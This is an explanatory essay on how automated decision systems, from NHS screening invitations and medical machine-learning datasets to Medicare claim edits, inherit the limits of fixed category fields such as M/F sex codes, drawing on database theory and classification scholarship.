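# How automated decision systems inherit the rigid categories of administrative data

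## Category fields and the systems that rely on them

Insurers, hospitals and governments rely on administrative data, the records they keep to register people, bill them, pay them and call them to appointments. Much of this data is held in category fields, which accept one value from a fixed list, such as M or F for sex, citizen or non-citizen, and single or married. The value recorded for a person can differ from what is true of them. Automated decision systems act on the recorded value when they send letters, return insurance claims, stop payments and calculate risk scores, often with nothing else to check it against.

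### A man who needs a smear test

Suppose a 40-year-old transgender man in England has a cervix and is registered as male with his general practitioner (GP). Like most people with a cervix, he should consider having a smear, a test that can find changes in the cervix before they turn into cancer. The National Health Service (NHS) offers routine screening between the ages of 25 and 64, normally every five years, and uses the sex on the GP's register to decide whom to invite. Public Health England (2020) explained that everyone registered as female is invited unless their medical record shows that they have no cervix. An NHS leaflet with a revision date of August 2026 describes much the same arrangement. The man therefore gets no automatic invitation. He can opt in through his GP or a clinic, but only if he knows that he has to ask.

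The rule checks anatomy only for patients with an F, whose invitation can be cancelled if they have no cervix. Patients with an M are not invited, even if they have one. The opposite mistake is milder, in that a trans woman with an F may be invited to a test she cannot have until her GP reports that she is not eligible. A patient who is never invited also cannot use the home test that the NHS is introducing for people who have not attended after earlier invitations, because it requires an invitation. SSLMCs' *Patients aged under 18 years*, guidance for GPs in Surrey and Sussex, explains that trans men with an M do get invitations to screening for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a swelling of the body's main artery, although they are not at high risk of it.

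Laurie Hodierne, a trans doctor, told the BBC that his GP surgery had re-registered him as male without his asking, so he gets no automatic invitations to cervical screening, according to PinkNews' *For trans men and non-binary people, cervical screenings aren't a debate* (2021). Other trans men leave an F on their records so that they keep receiving invitations. Greg, whom Public Health England (2019) interviewed, was still addressed as "Ms" in his recall letter, partly because he feared that a correction would take him off the list. In the interview study *Transgender Men's and Non‐Binary People's Experiences of Cervical Cancer Screening*, a man in his thirties gives a similar reason for not changing his legal gender.

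The number of people the rule affects is harder to determine. *Attitudes of transgender men and non-binary people to cervical screening*, a UK survey, included 64 participants who were eligible for screening. Of these, 37 had attended at least once and eight had never received an invitation. Berner, who led the work, told Cancer Research UK (2021) that a male marker makes an appointment less likely, but also cited stigma and discrimination, so the field cannot fully explain low attendance.

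The men who keep an F make the data harder for later researchers to interpret, because their recorded value is now partly a response to the invitation rule. *Sex Trouble* (Albert and Delano, 2022), a critique of how medical machine learning uses sex data, describes a related effect. It suggests that before records had a separate place for gender identity, many transgender patients may have changed the sex entry to improve their chances of respectful treatment. The meaning of an M or an F at a given hospital can therefore depend on what patients stood to gain or lose by it.

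### The same letter in other systems

The M in a health record is officially administrative. HL7, an organisation whose standards let record systems exchange data, defined the field as the gender a patient has "for administration and record keeping purposes", but the same entry said that gender "drives many clinical processes". An HL7 change request, *Gender can't drive clinical processes if it's administrative*, objected to this. HL7 later specified that systems should not infer a specific clinical meaning from the field unless the organisations exchanging the data have agreed on one. An M on the GP's register also does not establish sex assigned at birth, which NHS England guidance of October 2026 uses to allocate hospital ward accommodation, according to the charity Gendered Intelligence's statement *NHS "single-sex" Guidance* (2026).

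In the United States, unlike in the NHS, the M in a patient's record would also go on an insurance claim. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, tells clinics in *Key Patient & Claim Information* to enter M or F from the patient's records. Jane's *Patient's Date of Birth & Legal Sex*, a help page for clinic software, defines the field as the sex the insurance company has on file. By that definition, M can be the correct entry without describing the patient's body. If the M conflicts with the insurer's file or appears on a claim for a cervical smear, a claim edit (an automatic check for fields that appear inconsistent) may hold up payment. Posnack (2021), writing as a US health IT official in *Enhancing Person-Centered Care Through Inclusive Standards Development*, listed denied claims of this sort alongside missed screening notices and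 wrong reference ranges on laboratory tests.

Hospital records also become training data. MIMIC-IV is a widely used research dataset from a single Boston hospital, and its main description had more than 1,500 citations by May 2025. Its documentation defines the gender column as "the genotypical sex of the patient", which refers to chromosomes. The column takes one character, cannot be blank, and belongs to a table of information that is supposed to stay the same for life. But *The edstays table*, MIMIC's documentation page for emergency visits to the same hospital, defines gender as the administrative gender in the hospital's system.

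Barlas (2025), in *A Critical Look at a Critical Care Dataset*, noticed that the dataset's descriptions conflict in this way and pointed out that the hospital is unlikely to have run a genetic test on every patient. The documentation doesn't say whether the value comes from an identity document, a form the patient filled in, or a clerk's impression. A clerk's M has in effect become a claim about chromosomes that nobody examined. The problem isn't visible in the totals. Brown University's *Dataset Demographics* lists 191,984 female and 172,643 male patients, which accounts for all 364,627. Two heart-ultrasound datasets, one of them from the MIMIC family, have the same limitation. According to *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025), the health record offered only binary sex.

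Developers who train a model on a category field usually treat its entries as ground truth, the values assumed to be correct when a system is trained, tested or run.

### How a model takes in a field

The screening invitation comes from a rule-based system, which applies conditions that people wrote. Anyone can read the condition and see that the man falls outside it. A learned system, whose behaviour developers fitted to past data, may contain no such condition to read. The developers choose an objective, a quantity to minimise or maximise, such as the number of wrong predictions on past cases, and training adjusts the model to improve it. A category field can enter this process as an input, as the label the model has to predict, or as a filter on whose records the data includes.

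Albert and Delano discuss several models that search health records for patients who might benefit from PrEP, a medicine that reduces the risk of HIV infection. In the model by Marcus and colleagues, male sex was one of the six most predictive inputs (the facts a model predicts from), and the algorithm could not identify cases among patients recorded as F. A transgender woman's score could therefore depend on whether her record had an M or an F, even though her body and sexual history were the same. Albert and Delano found no machine-learning paper using health records that discussed how the sex data was collected or what it meant. They suggest that researchers use the field partly because it is almost always filled in. In their view, "sex is more like 'family history' than it is like 'age'", so a researcher has to ask what the entry covers before using it.

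When a model is trained to predict a category field, training treats the recorded value as the right answer. Automatic gender recognition is software that assigns people a gender, typically from a photograph. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) objects that the usual options, male and female, are terms for sex being used for gender. In *A Statistical Method for Quality Assessment of Demographic Variables in EHR Data*, Wang uses diagnosis codes that apply to only one sex to calculate the probability that a patient is female or male, and so to find inconsistent health records. If a label is wrong, a training objective that counts errors will count the true answer as an error and push the model away from it.

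Filtering can remove patients from a dataset before a model is trained. OHDSI, a research network that converts health records into a common format, automatically checks for patients recorded as one sex who have diagnoses or procedures specific to the other. It advises researchers to exclude these patients from an analysis unless the data provider confirms a case of gender reassignment and the analysis does not assume that the recorded sex is sex at birth. However, the format's specification requires the recorded sex to be sex at birth. If a transgender man recorded as male has a cervical smear, the procedure may therefore make his record look implausible. A model trained on the remaining records will have no examples like him, and if the test data went through the same filter, the model's measured accuracy will not reflect the gap. Clinical quality measures have a similar weakness because,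 as HL7 explains, they often use demographic fields simply to decide whom to include or exclude.

### Five kinds of misfit

Different faults can trigger OHDSI's check, and they need different remedies. The simplest is a wrong value, as when a clerk types M for F. Software can also introduce wrong values. In a forum thread, *Plausible gender checks and ICD-9 > SNOMED mappings*, a user found female patients recorded as having an inflammatory disorder of the male genital organs. Most had a code for inflammation of the cervix, vagina and vulva, which a conversion table had turned into the male condition.

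An outdated value was right when someone entered it. For example, if a woman has her cervix removed and her GP's file is not updated, she keeps getting cervical screening letters.

Some people fit none of the values a field allows. Jane's software lets a clinic record a patient's sex as X, but leaves both the M and F boxes on the claim form blank. Noridian, a company that processes Medicare claims, says in its *CMS-1500 Claim Form Instructions* that it will return a form with neither box marked, or with both, as unprocessable. HL7 added an X for non-binary patients to an older messaging standard, and calls this an intentional stop-gap. A residual category such as "other" or "unknown" would also give these patients an option to tick, but it would record little about them.

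The man with the M has a different problem because his record merges several facts in one field. According to HL7, a single data element commonly captures both sex and gender as though they were one thing. His M is correct for his identity but gives the wrong information about his organs. This kind of merging also affects people who aren't transgender. Women before and after menopause share an F, although Albert and Delano point out that their oestrogen levels differ.

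Finally, a field can describe the wrong unit, such as a household instead of a person or a year instead of a fortnight. Someone who earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half has an annual income of $26,000. Dividing that by 26 puts $1,000 in the record for every fortnight, which is wrong each time even though the annual figure is correct.

A wrong value is a recording error, because the right value was on the list and someone entered another. Most outdated values are also recording errors, because entering the new value corrects them. The exception is an outdated value in a field whose design does not allow for change, such as MIMIC-IV's lifetime column, which is a case of categorical misspecification. Categorical misspecification is a fault in the list of categories or in what people take the field to measure. It also includes values missing from the list,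 merged facts and wrong units.

Better data entry helps only with recording errors. Training clerks, checking entries twice and auditing them against documents all make it more likely that the recorded value is the best one on the list. For the man who needs a smear, M may already be the best one, and he would still not get the letter even if two careful clerks had checked the entry. Changing it to F would get him the letter, perhaps addressed to "Ms", but would make other parts of his record wrong. Extra care can even do harm, since staff at Hodierne's surgery presumably thought they were putting his record in order.

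### Whether every ground truth is a construction

An M in a sex field can be right for addressing a letter but wrong for planning a cervical smear, which raises doubt about whether any such value is simply true. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, that every ground truth is a human construction. The term goes back to remote sensing, where one definition restricts it to direct measurement at ground level, excluding interpretation of data from a distance. They argue that even direct measurement depends on choices about instruments, timing and the list of labels, and that people could have chosen differently.

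One of their examples is a popular dataset of mushrooms, which drew on a field guide. The guide's information supported three classes: edible, poisonous and of unknown edibility. Whoever prepared the data grouped the unknown mushrooms with the poisonous ones. This is sensible for someone deciding whether to eat a mushroom, but some of the mushrooms labelled poisonous may well be edible. Users of the dataset can no longer tell which labels are in doubt, because it did not preserve the third class.

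Some constructed categories predict better and serve decisions better than others, so calling them all constructed settles rather little. In another of the paper's examples, investigators trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types and got 74% accuracy. They then assigned the same pixels to five broader classes, and a new model reached 92%. Högberg and colleagues say that nobody can call either list right without knowing its use. But once there is a use, such as choosing a landing site for a rover, the question has an answer, because planners can ask which distinctions the landing depends on.

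Accuracy alone does not show whether a set of categories is detailed enough. Merging classes can raise accuracy but never lower it, because predictions that confused the merged classes now count as correct. This holds even if the merged list no longer separates safe ground from unsafe ground. An M/F field has the same advantage over a more detailed one, so a high score on it is weak evidence that two values are enough.

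Högberg and colleagues mostly answer blunter objections, such as the claims that datasets just represent natural facts or that more data would remove the problem. Their argument does not require all ground truths to be equally good, and they recommend building several for the same problem and comparing the results. A "has a cervix" field would also be a construction, because someone would have to decide who fills it in, when to update it, and what to enter for a patient who does not know. It would still indicate who needs a cervical smear better than M or F does, and Albert and Delano recommend that researchers consider this kind of organ inventory where one exists.

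## What classification and database theory predict

The designer of a patient record has to choose whether to store "has a cervix" as a yes-or-no field, include the cervix in a list of organs, or have the software work out the answer from a history of operations. All three designs give the same answer until surgeons remove the patient's cervix. The history of operations then gives the right answer once someone records the surgery, but the yes-or-no field stays wrong until someone remembers to change it separately.

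### Fields as design choices

Kent, who worked on data systems at IBM, argued in *Data and Reality* (1978) that choices of this kind occur throughout a database. He compared data structures to maps, which may show highways in red although no highway is red. Designers also have to choose what counts as one thing. People think of islands as separate and permanent, but a lower water level would join some of them together. Similarly, a benefits agency has to choose whether two adults who share a kitchen are one household or two. Vocabulary influences these choices as well. In Kent's example, English speakers can call the link between a train and its departure time a "schedule", but they have no everyday word for what links an employee to a salary, so a designer is more likely to treat the schedule as a thing in its own right.

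The term "attribute" has no single definition either. *A Taxonomy for Entity-Relationship Models*, a questionnaire about database design, offers several. Under one of them, an attribute is the way a record represents a fact, so an employee listed at "6 feet" and another at "72 inches" might not count as having the same height. The training company Avancier, on its page about the book *Data and Reality*, quotes Kent's remark that a thing's category may depend on its position, environment or use. His example was his son's plastic letters, where an N turned on its side becomes a Z.

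Designers and users can easily forget that other designs were possible. Kent complained in *Choices in Practical Data Design* that design methods tend to produce a single design and neglect many others that could represent the same facts. In the 1978 book, he wrote that much of what looks like users learning the system is a struggle to fit their problem to the tool, until they accept its assumptions as fact and dismiss the cases where it fails as trivial.

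Kent still thought databases could work, because people can agree on a view of reality that is good enough for a purpose. They usually manage this when the purpose is narrow and few people are involved, as with a warehouse's stock records. Agreement is harder for a multinational company that wants consistent personnel, production and customer data. He also wondered whether conversations with secretaries and clerks had been more essential to record keeping than anyone realised. A screening program that receives only the letter M can't make up for a misleading entry the way a receptionist who knows the patient can.

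### A patient who is neither M nor not M

E. F. Codd, also at IBM, proposed the relational model in 1970. It keeps data in tables, typically with a row for each person or thing and a column for each attribute. Codd later gave it a marker for missing values, the null, and a logic with three truth values: true, false and unknown. Comparing a null with anything gives unknown, and negating unknown gives unknown. A query returns only the rows for which its condition is true.

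Suppose a clinic has three patients and Chris's sex field is null.

| Patient | Recorded sex | sex = 'M' | NOT (sex = 'M') |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | M | true | false |
| Ann | F | false | true |
| Chris | null | unknown | unknown |

A search for patients whose sex is M returns Ben, and a search for patients whose sex is not M returns Ann. Neither returns Chris, whose sex is null. Even a search for "M or not M", which in ordinary logic covers everybody, returns only Ben and Ann. To find Chris, the programmer has to search for nulls explicitly. SQL, the standard language for these databases, treats nulls differently when checking data entry, because it rejects a row only if the check comes out false. A rule that sex must be M or F therefore accepts Chris's null unless the designer has separately banned nulls.

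A designer can avoid this by using a code for missing information. *Chapter 13*, from an SQL guide, gives the international standard codes for sex as 0 for unknown, 1 for male, 2 for female and 9 for not applicable. These are ordinary values, so a search for everyone whose code is not 1 now finds Chris along with the women. If the programmer assumed that everyone who is not male is female, Chris will get letters meant for women.

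Some nulls mean that a field does not apply, rather than that its value is missing. *Nulls Again* (Kent, 1992) describes Sam, who is homeless and unemployed. Sam's address and employer are neither equal nor unequal, because there is nothing to compare. But in the database, Sam's empty address looks the same as that of a tenant who skipped the question. *Limitations of Record Based Information Models* (Kent, 1979) had already listed homogeneity, the expectation that the same facts are relevant to everyone, among the basic assumptions behind records.

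Darwen (2012), in *How To Handle Missing Information Without Using NULL*, objected that a single null covers every reason a value may be missing. Codd had proposed two kinds of null, one for unknown values and one for values that do not apply, which would have required a fourth truth value. According to *The Meaning of Null in Databases and Programming Languages*, nobody implemented this, largely because it was complex, and even the two kinds would have needed subdividing. Adding kinds of null therefore has the same problem as adding values to the field.

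### When no record means no

A database also has to handle facts for which it has no row. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, named the usual solution the closed-world assumption, which treats a statement as false if the database does not imply it. For example, if an airline's database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, the answer is that the flight does not connect those cities. Under the opposite, open-world assumption, the missing entry would leave the question undecided.

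The assumption saves a great deal of storage. In one of Reiter's examples, four teachers and three students make 12 possible pairs, and the database lists only the four in which the teacher teaches the student. Without the assumption, someone would have to enter the other eight as negative facts before a query could return the teachers who do not teach student B. Reiter made clear that the assumption requires that "there are no gaps in our knowledge", a condition he thought most applications met.

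An airline can easily meet the assumption that its records are complete because it decides which flights exist. This is harder for a government recording births, marriages and citizenship, because people can be married or be citizens without the agency having a document to show it. The assumption is safest where making the record creates the fact, as when an agency issues a licence, and riskiest where the record is only evidence of something that happened elsewhere.

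Reiter also found a case in which the assumption leads to a contradiction. Suppose a file records that a woman is covered under programme A or programme B, but not which. Nothing in the database proves that A covers her, so this is treated as false, and the same goes for B. Together these conclusions contradict the file. Reiter proved that this cannot happen in a consistent database where each statement makes at most one positive claim, which rules out statements like "A or B". In practice, the offices for A and B might each refuse the woman without anybody noticing the contradiction.

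A system with a closed category set assumes that its list of values covers every case, which is separate from the closed-world assumption. Reiter (1981), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, likewise separated the closed-world assumption from domain closure, which holds that the only individuals who exist are those in the database. A system can make some of these assumptions without the others, and its designer may not notice which. For example, a person's citizenship may go unrecorded because a document is missing. If citizenship is a column, the person's entry is empty and their citizenship is treated as unknown. If the database instead has a table of citizens, the person is not in it and counts as a non-citizen.

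### Why working classifications fall short

In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) describe an ideal classification as one that sorts by a consistent principle, has mutually exclusive categories, and covers everything in its domain. They had found no working system that met these requirements and doubted that any could. For example, libraries follow a catalogue but put bestsellers on a separate shelf, and doctors disagree about where a controversial disease begins. An organisation may know about an anomaly but leave it out of its records because adding it would cost too much.

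The M/F field meets only the demand for mutually exclusive values, and only because the form accepts a single letter. It has no consistent principle if one clerk copies an identity document and another goes by appearance, and it does not cover patients whom neither letter describes.

A more complete list of categories can be harder to use, and it can produce data that looks more precise but is no more accurate. Bowker and Star studied the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which countries use to record causes of death. A 1927 manual on simultaneous causes had some 8,300 terms, which allowed 34 million combinations, and full instructions for doctors would have filled 61 volumes of 1,000 pages. Most doctors find death certificates boring and clinically unimportant. They have favourite categories, and autopsies often disagree with the code on the form.

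The book's most severe case is race classification in South Africa under apartheid, which assigned everyone to one of four main groups and made their rights depend on the result. More than 100,000 people appealed against their classification, and officials denied most appeals. Bowker and Star use the word "torque" for the strain on people whose lives conflict with their categories. Because apartheid was an extreme regime, the case shows how much harm a category can do, but not how often ordinary categories cause harm.

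### The people in "other"

Star and Bowker (2007), in *Enacting silence*, define residual categories as those that a classification system cannot formally represent. On a form they usually appear as a value such as "other" or "none of the above". Star (2010), in *Residual Categories*, points out that such a value can cover people in many different situations. Someone who refused to answer may have been afraid, or may not have understood the question. Someone whose answer was "incoherent" may have Alzheimer's disease or may speak a minority language. The value doesn't record why the listed categories didn't work for these people, so nobody can tell from it what they need.

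Classifiers usually put people in a residual category because there are few of them. In Australia and New Zealand, occupation codes ending in 99 cover jobs "not elsewhere classified", and statisticians assign jobs to these codes when too few people hold them to be numerically significant. Star notes that such a rule puts the prime minister in a residual category, and would do the same with a rare case of plague.

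Early AIDS cases show the harm this can do. An early name for the disease was gay-related immune deficiency. For several years, patients who were not gay men, such as recipients of blood transfusions, remained puzzling cases without a category, even though they were the best evidence that the disease had been classified wrongly.

The designers of the ICD reduced the information lost to residual categories by placing them at lower levels of the list. According to Bowker and Star, "not elsewhere classified" appears throughout the list but never at the top level, so a doctor who cannot name a heart condition exactly can still record that it concerns the heart. A field with the values M, F and other has just one level, so "other" records only that the person was neither M nor F.

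### Categories that change the people in them

A list that fits its population today may not fit it later. Hacking (2006), in *Kinds of People*, called people "moving targets" because studying and classifying them can change them, so the original description may no longer apply. Tsou (2025) explains this "looping effect" as a feedback loop. People diagnosed with depression, for example, may begin to express it as guilt because that is the stereotype, and psychiatrists may then have to revise the classification.

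Scholars disagree about how far classifying people changes them. Tsou (2007) resisted the claim that psychiatric conditions shift in response to being classified, arguing in *Hacking on the looping effects of psychiatric classifications* that researchers can identify conditions such as schizophrenia by a law-like biological regularity.

Administrative data is subject to a simpler effect, whichever side of this dispute is right. If the rule for screening invitations changes, an F in a GP's records will mean something different, even though the trans men who keep an F to get the invitations have not become a different kind of person. A model trained on the old records could then make errors on the new ones.

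### The case for a rigid list

Flexible categories have often favoured whoever applied them. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott describes lords who lent grain in small baskets and demanded repayment in large ones. A uniform measure ignored local custom, but it also stopped lords from doing this. The historian Theodore Porter argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials turn to strict numerical rules largely when outsiders distrust their judgement. Such rules can also help claimants, because it is easier to show that an official misapplied a published rule than that he judged badly.

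Bowker and Star give a good example of the alternative to rigid categories. In tuberculosis sanatoria, a patient's release date depended partly on how well he negotiated with the doctors, who thought middle-class patients were more reliable on leave. A fixed threshold on a lung test would have been cruder, but it would have been the same for patients of every class.

Fixed categories also make unequal treatment visible. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) explain in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* that most methods for detecting algorithmic discrimination need groups to compare. They criticise single-variable categories such as race for hiding context, but accept that these are easy to measure and act on. US state and local agencies that left race out of their COVID-19 data obscured the particular vulnerability of Black, Indigenous and Latinx people. Many African-American and Hispanic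 civil rights groups opposed letting people choose several races on the census because they feared a similar loss of distinctions that policy relied on.

A program can compare a one-letter code with a list at almost no cost, whereas someone has to read a free description. A claimant who can describe his circumstances freely can also adapt the description to the rule. Kent held that the justification for a tool is economic and has nothing to do with completeness.

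### Closed lists and stable lists

These arguments support a stable list, whose values keep the same published meanings from person to person and year to year. A closed list goes further by offering no option for people it does not cover, and some of the benefits do not require that restriction.

Equal treatment requires applying the same rule to people in the same situation. A list with an "other" option can do this if a published rule also covers "other". A closed list can prevent it, because it gives a man with a cervix and a man without one the same value, so neither is invited to cervical screening.

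Comparing data over time requires stable categories, but adding a new value does not always disrupt the comparison. The six-digit occupation codes sit inside four-digit groups, so statisticians can move a growing job out of its "99" code without changing the group's total. Comparison becomes harder when a new value draws people from several old ones, as a multiracial option does. The civil rights groups' concern was valid in that case, although statisticians could measure the shift by collecting both the old and the new answers for a time.

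A closed list of categories makes checking cheaper. "Other" is as easy to validate as "M", but if it sends the case to a person, someone has to be paid to review it. Whether the saving is worth it depends on how many people fall outside the list and how much a wrong decision harms them.

How well a form resists fraud depends more on whether it requires evidence than on whether its list of values is closed, because anyone can lie on a form with two boxes. "Other" becomes a loophole only if it brings better treatment than the named values do. A strict list can also create a market for the favoured value. Bowker and Star recount that when nineteenth-century authorities held ships in quarantine until they had a clean bill of health, a black market in clean bills soon appeared.

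The best argument for a closed list of categories is that it limits officials' discretion, since any case referred to a person gives that person power over it. But officials still choose which value on the list to enter, and under apartheid they had wide discretion in that choice. Published criteria and a working appeal process restrain officials whether the list is open or closed.

### What evidence could confirm or refute

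Theory shows what can fail, but not how often. Neither Reiter's logic nor Bowker and Star's archival research can be used to estimate how many people an insurer or a benefits agency misclassifies. The theory does lead to predictions that could turn out false.

If the lists of categories are at fault, many failures should continue even after data entry improves. This would be less likely if an audit found mainly typing mistakes and complaints fell sharply once staff corrected them. Kent's argument about purpose also implies that a field should cause more problems the further it is used from the office that collected it. He would be wrong if records shared between agencies caused problems no more often than records used only by the agency that collected them.

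The closed-world assumption should lead an agency to wrongly refuse some people because a record in their favour is missing, even though it has no evidence against them. Appeal files can test this because they show what changed the decision. If most successful appeals corrected a false entry, missing records would matter less than the assumption implies.

Adding a value such as X to M and F should help only until the data reaches a system with a shorter list, where a clerk or a program has to change X back to M or F or leave the field blank. X is therefore unlikely to pass intact through billing, laboratory and screening software, with patients getting the right care at each stage. People in "other" are also likely to have more varied needs than people in the named categories, so any single rule or prediction should suit them less well.

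Finally, people should report different values when the consequences change. If the NHS began inviting patients to screening based on the organs they have, some of the trans men who now keep an F on their records should switch to M. If hardly any did, fear of losing invitations was probably not why they kept the F.

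## Sex checks in American health insurance claims: the rules and the denial records

A claim edit, which is an automated check, can stop an American insurance claim if the patient's sex does not seem to match the diagnosis and procedure codes, even when the clinic entered everything correctly. Medicare used these edits for years and created codes that let claims bypass them. It switched off the edit for hospital stays in October 2024, but some private and state insurers have kept theirs.

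### How Medicare checks a hospital claim

Medicare pays for a hospital stay at a rate that depends on the stay's payment group. There were 775 groups in fiscal year 2025, according to CMS's *Inpatient Long Term Care Hospital Prospective Payment System FY 2025 Changes*. A program called the Grouper picks the group from the patient's diagnoses, procedures, age, sex and discharge status. It relies on the hospital to report all of these accurately and "does not make any attempt to edit the data for accuracy", according to CMS's *Updates to the Publication 100-04 Claims Processing Manual* (2024). Another program, the Medicare Code Editor, checks the claim first to reduce the chance that the Grouper uses inaccurate data.

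The hospital sends its claim to a contractor that processes claims for Medicare. The contractor's system gives the editor the patient's age, sex and discharge status, the discharge date, and up to 25 diagnoses and 25 procedures. The editor uses the discharge date to choose the right version of its tables, then looks up the codes. CMS publishes the tables in manuals such as *Definitions of Medicare Code Edits* (2022).

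Some of the tables list diagnoses that CMS accepts only at certain ages. RapidClaims' *ICD-10-CM coding rules*, a coding reference, counts 2,543 maternity diagnoses that are valid only for patients aged 9 to 64. If a hospital reports that a 78-year-old has delivered a baby, CMS considers this "clinically impossible" and presumes that either the age or the diagnosis is wrong. The contractor returns the claim, and hospital staff have to check the medical record and correct the error before resubmitting it. CMS wants contractors to return such claims without clerical handling where possible, so a claim can come back before anyone at the contractor has looked at it.

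The sex-conflict edit looked for inconsistencies between the patient's sex and any diagnosis or procedure. An edit of this type can detect that two entries conflict, but not that an entry is false. If a clerk types M for a woman with a broken wrist, the claim passes because both men and women break their wrists. But a claim for removing a man's cervix fails even if every entry is right. Assuming that a failed claim contains a wrong entry ignores the possibility that the edit's table is wrong about which combinations occur.

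Medicare has several ways of handling a suspicious entry besides returning the claim. If a hospital lists the same diagnosis twice, the contractor deletes the duplicate and processes the claim. If a diagnosis would not usually justify a hospital stay, the contractor may pay first and review the case later. If a hospital uses a code that does not specify left or right, it can explain why in a remark. One standard remark means that the hospital could not obtain the information, and another means that the physician could not determine the side clinically. A single null in a database would not distinguish between these two reasons for a missing value.

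The editor accepts only three codes for sex: 0 for unknown, 1 for male and 2 for female. On the claim these are U, M and F. If a hospital's records have an X for a non-binary patient, the X has to become one of these letters before the claim reaches the Grouper. U is probably the least misleading, but it reports as unknown something the hospital knows. CMS even tells hospitals to enter a false age, 123, for a patient who really is over 124. Nobody is known to have lived that long, so the instruction is harmless, but it shows how a program's limits can determine what goes into the record.

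### A pelvic examination on a patient recorded as M

Suppose a transgender man on Medicare has an M on his record and visits a clinic for a pelvic examination. Because the Medicare Code Editor handles only inpatient claims, his claim goes through the contractor's system for doctors' claims and the Common Working File, a national system that checks Medicare claims before payment. In 2009 both could apply sex edits. If the software found the examination on a list of procedures for women, Medicare would deny the claim.

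American insurers explain denials with a standard list of numbered reasons. Reason 7 means the procedure is inconsistent with the patient's gender, and reason 10 means the diagnosis is inconsistent with it. The clinic learns which entries conflict, but not whether to correct the recorded sex, correct the other entry or defend both.

In its *Instructions Regarding Processing Claims Rejecting for Gender/Procedure Conflict* (2009), CMS reported a growing number of denials under sex edits and called those for transgender and intersex patients "inappropriate". From April 2010 it offered two override codes to signal to the software that an apparent inconsistency is intended. The applicable code depended on where the patient received care.

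| Place of care | Program with the sex edit | Override |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's office or clinic | Contractor's system and Common Working File | KX, next to the procedure |
| Hospital outpatient department | Outpatient code editor and Common Working File | Condition code 45, on the whole claim |
| Hospital stay | Medicare Code Editor | None that the editor could process |

The last row results from a technical limitation. CMS issued a version of the instruction in October 2009 that covered the Medicare Code Editor, but replaced it in December because the editor "can't make the required changes". In the manual text issued with the replacement, CMS still told hospitals to put code 45 on any inpatient or outpatient claim of this kind. A hospital that did so for an inpatient would have added a code that the editor could not use. Even in 2024, CMS's list of the data that the editor needs did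 not include condition codes.

Code 45 was added to a list of codes for circumstances that hospitals can report on a claim. Some other codes on the list also mark people who do not fit a record system's assumptions. Code 18 is for a dependent wife who does not use her husband's surname, and code 19 is for a dependent child without the father's surname. Code 45 was originally called "Ambiguous Gender Category", although the gender of someone it applies to, such as a man with a cervix, may not be ambiguous. The national committee that maintains the list renamed the code gender incongruence in 2023.

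Anyone who sees code 45 on a claim learns that the patient is probably transgender or intersex. KX reveals less, because it means that the requirements in the insurer's medical policy have been met, and clinics also use it for reasons unrelated to sex. For the same reason, a researcher cannot count sex conflicts by counting KX codes.

KX overrides the sex edits for a single procedure, while code 45 overrides them for the whole claim, including any that might have caught a real mistake. Neither changes the patient's recorded sex, so the man in the example needs KX again at his next pelvic examination. If the clinic forgets it, Medicare may deny the same kind of claim it paid the year before.

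CMS explained in its instructions that both codes indicate to the contractor that the conflict is not an error. This is good evidence of categorical misspecification, because the agency that ran the check accepted that a carefully entered claim could fail it. But the codes make an exception for each such claim and leave the tables unchanged. The clinic also has to anticipate the conflict or work out the cause after a denial.

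### The end of the inpatient check

CMS deactivated the inpatient sex-conflict edit on 1 October 2024, following the annual payment rule it finalised in August. On the same date it inactivated a provision called "Designation of Sex" in its coding policy for doctors' claims. It then deleted the manual section on code 45 and KX.

In the manual update, CMS called the deleted text obsolete and said that the national billing committee already maintains instructions for codes on the claim form. This explains why CMS changed the manual, but not why it stopped checking for sex conflicts.

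CMS's removal of the sex-conflict edit looks more like a judgement that the check was wrong than a routine update, though the evidence is indirect. CMS told contractors to stop using the edit "for any dates of service", which includes hospital stays from before October 2024. Edits it had retired earlier, including one on nonspecific diagnoses in 2007 and one on bilateral procedures in 2015, still apply when a contractor processes an old claim with an old version of the editor. But CMS may just have wanted one rule for all claims.

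CMS kept the age-conflict edit, so it had not given up on consistency checks in general. It may have kept the edit because a date of birth records a single fact, whereas M or F may refer to a patient's identity, anatomy or legal status. The age tables can still be wrong about what is possible at 65, but a correct age means the same thing on every claim.

The Grouper still uses sex to choose a payment group, but CMS has removed the sex-conflict edit, one of the protections against a wrong entry. If a clerk enters M by mistake for a woman having a hysterectomy, that edit will no longer return the claim for correction.

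Later changes have not brought the edit back. CMS's *Update to the Internet Only Manual (IOM) Publication (Pub.) 100-04 Chapter 3* (2025) replaced some web links in the same part of the manual and left the edit deactivated. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi vacated parts of a 2024 health nondiscrimination rule to the extent that they covered gender identity, according to a notice by the federal health department, HHS (2026). That rule is separate from the hospital payment rule, so the decision does not revive the edit, but it could make it harder for patients to challenge insurers that still use one.

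### Checks outside Medicare's own system

In June 2025, Priority Health, a private insurer, still automatically denied claims for services billable only for a gender other than the one in its records for the patient. Its *Gender-specific services and condition code 45* tells hospitals and clinics to avoid these denials by reporting code 45, and says the company applies Medicare's 2009 instruction to its commercial, Medicare and Medicaid plans. (Medicaid is the joint federal and state insurance programme for people with low incomes.) CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, had deleted its own manual section on that instruction several months earlier.

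Members can also phone the company's customer service, without involving the clinic, and declare that they are transgender or transitioning. Claims for gender-specific services then go to review instead of being denied automatically. This is a form of abstention, since the software does not decide the claim and a person can look at it. But members have to know about the option and tell their insurer something they may prefer to keep private. A patient who has never heard of the check will probably discover it when a claim is denied.

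Companies that supply coding software can also keep a sex check in use. IMO Health, which sells coding content to hospitals and clinics, announced in *FY 2025 Final IPPS Rule* that it would continue to support sex-conflict edits for diagnosis codes because it believed "there is still value in retaining this content". Medicare had switched the edit off, but a hospital using such a product could still get a warning before sending a claim.

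Medicare's manual also serves as a model for other claim-checking software. Optum's *Advanced Communication Engine Smart Edits* describes an edit that returns claims when the main diagnosis does not suit the patient's age, and cites the Medicare manual. CMS still checks age, but if companies have copied its sex edits in the same way, each company will have to decide whether to follow CMS in dropping them.

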